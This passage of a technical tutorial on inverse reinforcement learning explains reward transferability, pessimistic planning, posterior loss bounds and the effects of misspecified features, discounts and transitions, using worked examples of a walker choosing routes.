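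They also show that identifiable rewards may not transfer when the fit is only approximate. Their example has two states, with a true reward of 0 in the first and 1 in the second. In one environment, actions have no effect on the next state. In the other, one action in one state has a tiny effect. Together the two environments satisfy the rank condition of Rolland and colleagues, so unlimited data would determine the reward up to a constant. But both experts are also almost optimal under the exact opposite of the true reward, because their actions barely affect the next state, if at all. Suppose that in a third environment an agent in the second state can choose whether to leave it. With γ = 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the expert would leave on 34% of visits, and a planner with the reversed reward would leave on 64%.

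Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle. Each environment has a set of reward changes that its expert's behaviour can't reveal, and these changes form a flat subspace. The *principal angles* between two such subspaces measure how differently they point. The first angle is always zero, because neither expert reveals a constant. If the second angle is θ₂ and both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward, that reward is ε-transferable to every possible environment, with

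ε = ε̂ / (η σ sin²(θ₂/2))

Here η and σ describe how strongly the objective curves. The rank condition only requires θ₂ to be above zero, but halving a small θ₂ roughly quadruples the bound. A second theorem shows that a reward recovered from a single expert transfers to environments whose largest principal angle from the original is small.

In a windy grid, one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. With stronger winds, the two environments differed more and the recovered rewards worked better in a south wind and in a windless grid with relabelled actions. The experiments used between a thousand and a million demonstrations per expert. The theoretical bound is much less encouraging, because for a softmax expert it contains a factor of exp(2R/(β(1 − γ))), where R is the largest absolute reward. With R = 1, β = 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor is about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen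 and Kamgarpour suggest that an analysis restricted to rewards with fewer dimensions, such as linear ones, could give a better bound.

### Planning pessimistically

A planner who knows which weights are uncertain can take this into account. Zhu and colleagues prove that doing so can reduce the expected loss when the data are people's judgements about which of two responses is better, rather than demonstrations. According to their Theorem 1.2, there are problems in which a *greedy* planner, who takes the action with the highest estimated reward, has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every sample size n above one, while the loss of a *pessimistic* planner, who allows for the uncertainty, shrinks as 1/√n. Their Theorem 3.9 gives an example with four possible actions.

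Greedy planning is risky when people have rarely compared some action with the others. A few lucky judgements can make that action look best, and a greedy planner selects whatever looks best. The pessimistic planner proceeds in three steps:

1. Find the most probable weights ŵ.
2. Form a confidence set of all weights within a distance f of ŵ, measuring distance by Σ, the average of xxᵀ over the feature differences x in the compared pairs.
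3. Score each policy by its worst value over this set, and choose the policy with the highest score.

If μ is a policy's expected feature vector and v is a fixed reference vector, the score is

ŵ·(μ − v) − f‖μ − v‖_{Σ⁻¹}

The second term penalises policies whose features the comparisons barely cover. (A small multiple of the identity matrix is added to Σ when it has no inverse.) The resulting bound on the loss depends on how well the data cover the best policy, but not the bad ones.

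The reference vector v matters because comparisons give information only about differences between actions. Suppose two actions have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives no information about the first weight, so with v = 0 the penalty on both actions can become arbitrarily large, even though that weight doesn't affect the choice between them. Setting v = (1, 0) prevents this.

We can apply the same idea to demonstrations by using the curvature matrix in place of Σ, though neither theorem covers this. If we take the walker's usual route as the reference and deduct 1.64 standard errors, or 0.48, from the detour's estimated value, the planner accepts the bad detour 1% of the time instead of 25%. But if the detour were worth +0.2, the planner would reject it 83% of the time. Pessimism is therefore a good policy when the familiar option is acceptable and a mistake would have serious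 consequences.

Zhu and colleagues connect their result to the training of InstructGPT, which penalizes the policy for moving too far from the original model. Such a penalty also keeps the policy close to the responses that the data cover.

### Bounds from a posterior over the weights

Brown and Niekum use a posterior distribution over the weights to estimate how badly a given policy might do. They draw weight vectors with ‖w‖₁ = 1 from the posterior and, for each one, solve the decision problem to find how much the policy loses against the best policy for those weights. They sort the losses and report a high quantile, known in finance as the *value at risk*. To allow for the limited number of draws, they pick a slightly larger loss than the sample quantile. With 1,000 independent draws, a 95% confidence bound on the 95% quantile is the 961st smallest loss.

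Suppose the only candidates are the walker's true weights (0.7, −0.3) and the weights (1, 0), and rain has deepened the mud. Under the true weights, going through the mud loses 0.31 compared with going round. Under (1, 0), going round loses 0.2 compared with going through. After the ten-day log from the earlier comparison of these two vectors, the true weights have a probability of 65% and (1, 0) has 35%, so the 95% quantile of the loss is 0.31 for going through the mud and 0.2 for going round. After the hundred-day log, the true weights have a probability of 99.7%, and the quantile for going round falls to zero.

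Brown and Niekum tested the method on 200 random grids with eight features. With one demonstration, the bound on the 95% quantile averaged 0.94 and was at least as large as the true loss in 98% of trials. With nine, it averaged 0.13. Syed and Schapire's guarantee, which holds for any true weights, gives a bound of 143 from one demonstration, and lowering that bound to 0.94 takes 23,146 demonstrations.

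Three policies were ranked in a driving simulator after one demonstration of safe driving. The feature-count bound in the table is the largest difference between a policy's feature expectations and the demonstrator's.

| Policy | Collisions | Feature-count bound | Posterior bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
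| stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature-count bound ranks the safe policy last because that policy drives in a different lane from the demonstrator, and lane features are active far more often than collisions occur. The posterior gives little probability to weights that put so much emphasis on lanes, so it ranks all three policies correctly.

The posterior bound is much tighter because it relies on a model of the expert, but it can fail if that model is wrong. When the expert took a random action 20% of the time, assuming a nearly perfect expert often produced bounds below the true loss. Assuming a noisier expert made the bounds accurate again.

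A posterior can also guide the choice of policy. Expected return is linear in the weights, so the policy with the lowest average loss is the best policy for the average weights. After the ten-day log, the average weights are (0.805, −0.195), which make the long way the best rainy route. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* applies this idea to all the rewards that fit an expert equally well. The paper recommends planning with their average because picking any one of them is optimistic, and planning for the worst one is often too cautious and hard to compute. The average depends on the prior. Giving equal weight to every reward table with entries between −1 and 1 makes some expert policies more probable than others before anyone has seen a demonstration, so the paper derives priors that avoid this.

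### A missing feature

So far, the only source of error has been a shortage of data. Wrong assumptions cause errors that remain however long the log is.

Abbeel and Ng consider a true reward w∗·φ(s) + ε(s), where ε is the part that the features cannot express. They bound the imitator's extra loss by noting that, once its feature expectations match the expert's, only ε can make the two returns differ. The difference is at most 2‖ε‖_∞ per step, or 2‖ε‖_∞/(1 − γ) in total, where ‖ε‖_∞ is the largest absolute value of ε. This bound applies to imitation in the original environment and does not limit the error in the recovered weights.

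Suppose the short cut passes a viewpoint that adds 0.3 to the walker's reward, and the analyst has no feature for views. The three routes now return 1.25, 0.85 and 0.70. With β = 1 and unlimited data, the log-odds give

w₁ + w₂ = 0.40

w₁ + 1.5w₂ = 0.55

and the solution is (0.1, 0.3). Both routes with a view are also hazardous, so the analyst concludes that the walker enjoys hazard. These weights reproduce the log exactly, yet they value the detour at 1.0 instead of −0.2. In the rain, they would send the walker through the deep mud, for a true return of 0.69, when taking the short cut and stopping would give 0.85.

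In general, let v be the weight on the missing feature, c its covariances with the included features across the expert's trajectories, and C the covariance matrix of the included features. For small v, matching the feature expectations gives

ŵ ≈ w∗ + vC⁻¹c

If the missing feature is uncorrelated with the others, the remaining weights stay about the same. When the missing feature is the viewpoint, C⁻¹c = (−2, 2), and the formula happens to be exact: (0.7, −0.3) + 0.3 × (−2, 2) = (0.1, 0.3). The inverse of C makes this shift large because progress and hazard are strongly correlated in the walker's log, which also makes the weights imprecise.

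### The best-fitting weights

When no weights reproduce the expert's behaviour, the estimates still settle down as data accumulate. They approach the weights whose predicted distribution of trajectories is closest to the expert's in Kullback–Leibler divergence:

minimise over w: Σ_τ P_E(τ) log(P_E(τ)/P_w(τ))

where P_E is the expert's distribution and P_w the model's. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour define their w∗ in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as these best-fitting weights, so their error bounds hold for misspecified models too. More data bring the estimate closer to the best-fitting weights, but the divergence between those weights' predictions and the expert's behaviour stays the same.

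Standard errors measure only how far the estimates are likely to be from the best-fitting weights, which may not be the true weights. An analyst who didn't know about the viewpoint could watch the walker for a million days and report a weight on hazard of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.005, when the true weight is −0.3. That analyst's model would fit perfectly, so a good fit doesn't rule out this kind of error.

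Imitation is more robust here as well. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that if the score in a later test is a weighted sum of the same features, matching the expert's features directly limits the gap between the learner's score and the expert's, even without an accurate model of the expert's trajectories. This applies only where the features still match, which a new environment does not guarantee.

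### An expert who is neither optimal nor softmax

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which mistakes about the expert are harmless. A mistake is harmless if the recovered reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward or, under a stricter standard, ranks all policies in the same order. They assume that data is unlimited, that the expert can reach every state, and that the assumed model of the expert can reproduce the observed policy.

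| Assumed expert | Same optimal policies if the real expert ... | Same ranking of all policies if the real expert ... |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | fits the model exactly and shows every optimal action | no guarantee |
| Boltzmann-rational | tries every action and takes the optimal ones most often | is Boltzmann-rational at any temperature |
| Softmax | has no simple description | is a softmax expert at any temperature |

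The Boltzmann-rational model is therefore the most robust of the three by the first standard. The softmax walker meets its condition, because the best action is the most frequent one both at the start and in the mud. The analyst fitted the Boltzmann-rational model to this walker's log and got the weights (−0.33, 0.73). The best route under these weights is cut-push, as the theorem guarantees, although both signs are wrong. In the rain, the same weights lead to the deep mud, for a loss of 0.31.

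The condition that the model can reproduce the policy matters for the last column. If the temperature is wrong but the weights are unbounded, the analyst gets only the scale of the weights wrong. When the tight bound ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1 kept the model from fitting the policy, the analyst recovered weights that rewarded hazard.

Skalse and Abate add that these guarantees still hold if the agent starts somewhere else, but for unrestricted rewards they may fail if the transitions or the discount change.

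Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error in a recovered reward by removing shaping from the true and recovered rewards, scaling each to length 1 and taking half the distance between them. The error is 0 when the two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 when they are exact opposites. They prove that if the assumed policy changes continuously with the reward, as it does for the softmax and Boltzmann-rational models, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can produce a reward error of nearly 1.

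This result depends on which rewards the analyst allows. The theorem assumes that they include every reward table of some fixed length. Some of these tables consist almost entirely of shaping, plus a tiny part that affects behaviour. Reversing that part hardly changes the policy but reverses the ranking of all policies. In a linear reward with identifiable weights of fixed length, the part that affects behaviour can't be made arbitrarily small, so a small enough error in the policy does imply a small error in the weights. How small the policy error must be depends on the curvature, and for the walker it must be very small.

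### A wrong discount or wrong transitions

For unrestricted rewards, Skalse and Abate also prove that any error in the discount or the transitions, however small, can produce a distance of at least 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees between the two rewards). The discount result applies to every environment in which actions have some effect.

Suppose an analyst assumes γ = 0.91 when the expert's discount is 0.9. The analyst can add a toll of 91 followed by a refund of 100 at the next step without changing the model's predictions. At the true discount, the refund is worth only 90, which leaves a net loss of 1. Making both a thousand times larger would raise the loss to 1,000 and fit the demonstrations just as well. The theorems therefore describe what can happen when such rewards are allowed. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of rewards may remove these cases, if the set still contains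 the true reward.

The walker's features can't express an arbitrary toll, but a wrong discount still distorts the weights. Suppose the analyst assumes γ = 0.9 instead of 1. Choices in the mud still give w₁ + w₂ = 0.40. At the start, the future now counts for less, and the equation becomes

0.05w₁ + 0.5w₂ + 0.9 × 0.913 = 0.763

where 0.913 is the value of being in the mud and 0.763 is the log-odds of the short cut. The solution is (0.57, −0.17). The signs are right, but the walker now appears willing to accept 3.3 units of hazard for a unit of progress instead of 2.3. The detour's estimated value is +0.05, so a planner with unlimited data would accept it every time.

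A mistake about transitions can produce the same wrong weights. If the analyst knows the discount but believes that the short cut leads to the road on one day in ten, fitting the walker's choices gives the same equation. The analyst could detect this mistake from a log of where the walker went, but could not detect the wrong discount that way, because the model with γ = 0.9 reproduces every choice.

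### Checking recovered weights against known ones

A person's true reward weights are unknown, so researchers usually check recovery on simulated experts. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, two types of expert crossed a 6 by 6 grid with four kinds of terrain. One type preferred grass, the other preferred rocks, and neither could enter the water. The researchers sampled ten trajectories from each type, shuffled them and removed the labels. Their algorithm had to sort the trajectories by type, estimate each type's four weights by maximum entropy and infer which squares were forbidden. The researchers then compared the estimated weights with those that generated the data.

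The paper presents the comparison as a successful recovery of both sets of preferences. The test was favourable, because the simulated experts followed the same maximum-entropy model that the algorithm assumes. It also can't confirm a weight on water, because the experts had to avoid water whatever weight their reward gave it.

In the inferred map, the algorithm correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary squares that neither type of expert had visited. This mistake doesn't affect the original routes, but a planner that later needed a route through one of those squares would take a detour or find no route.
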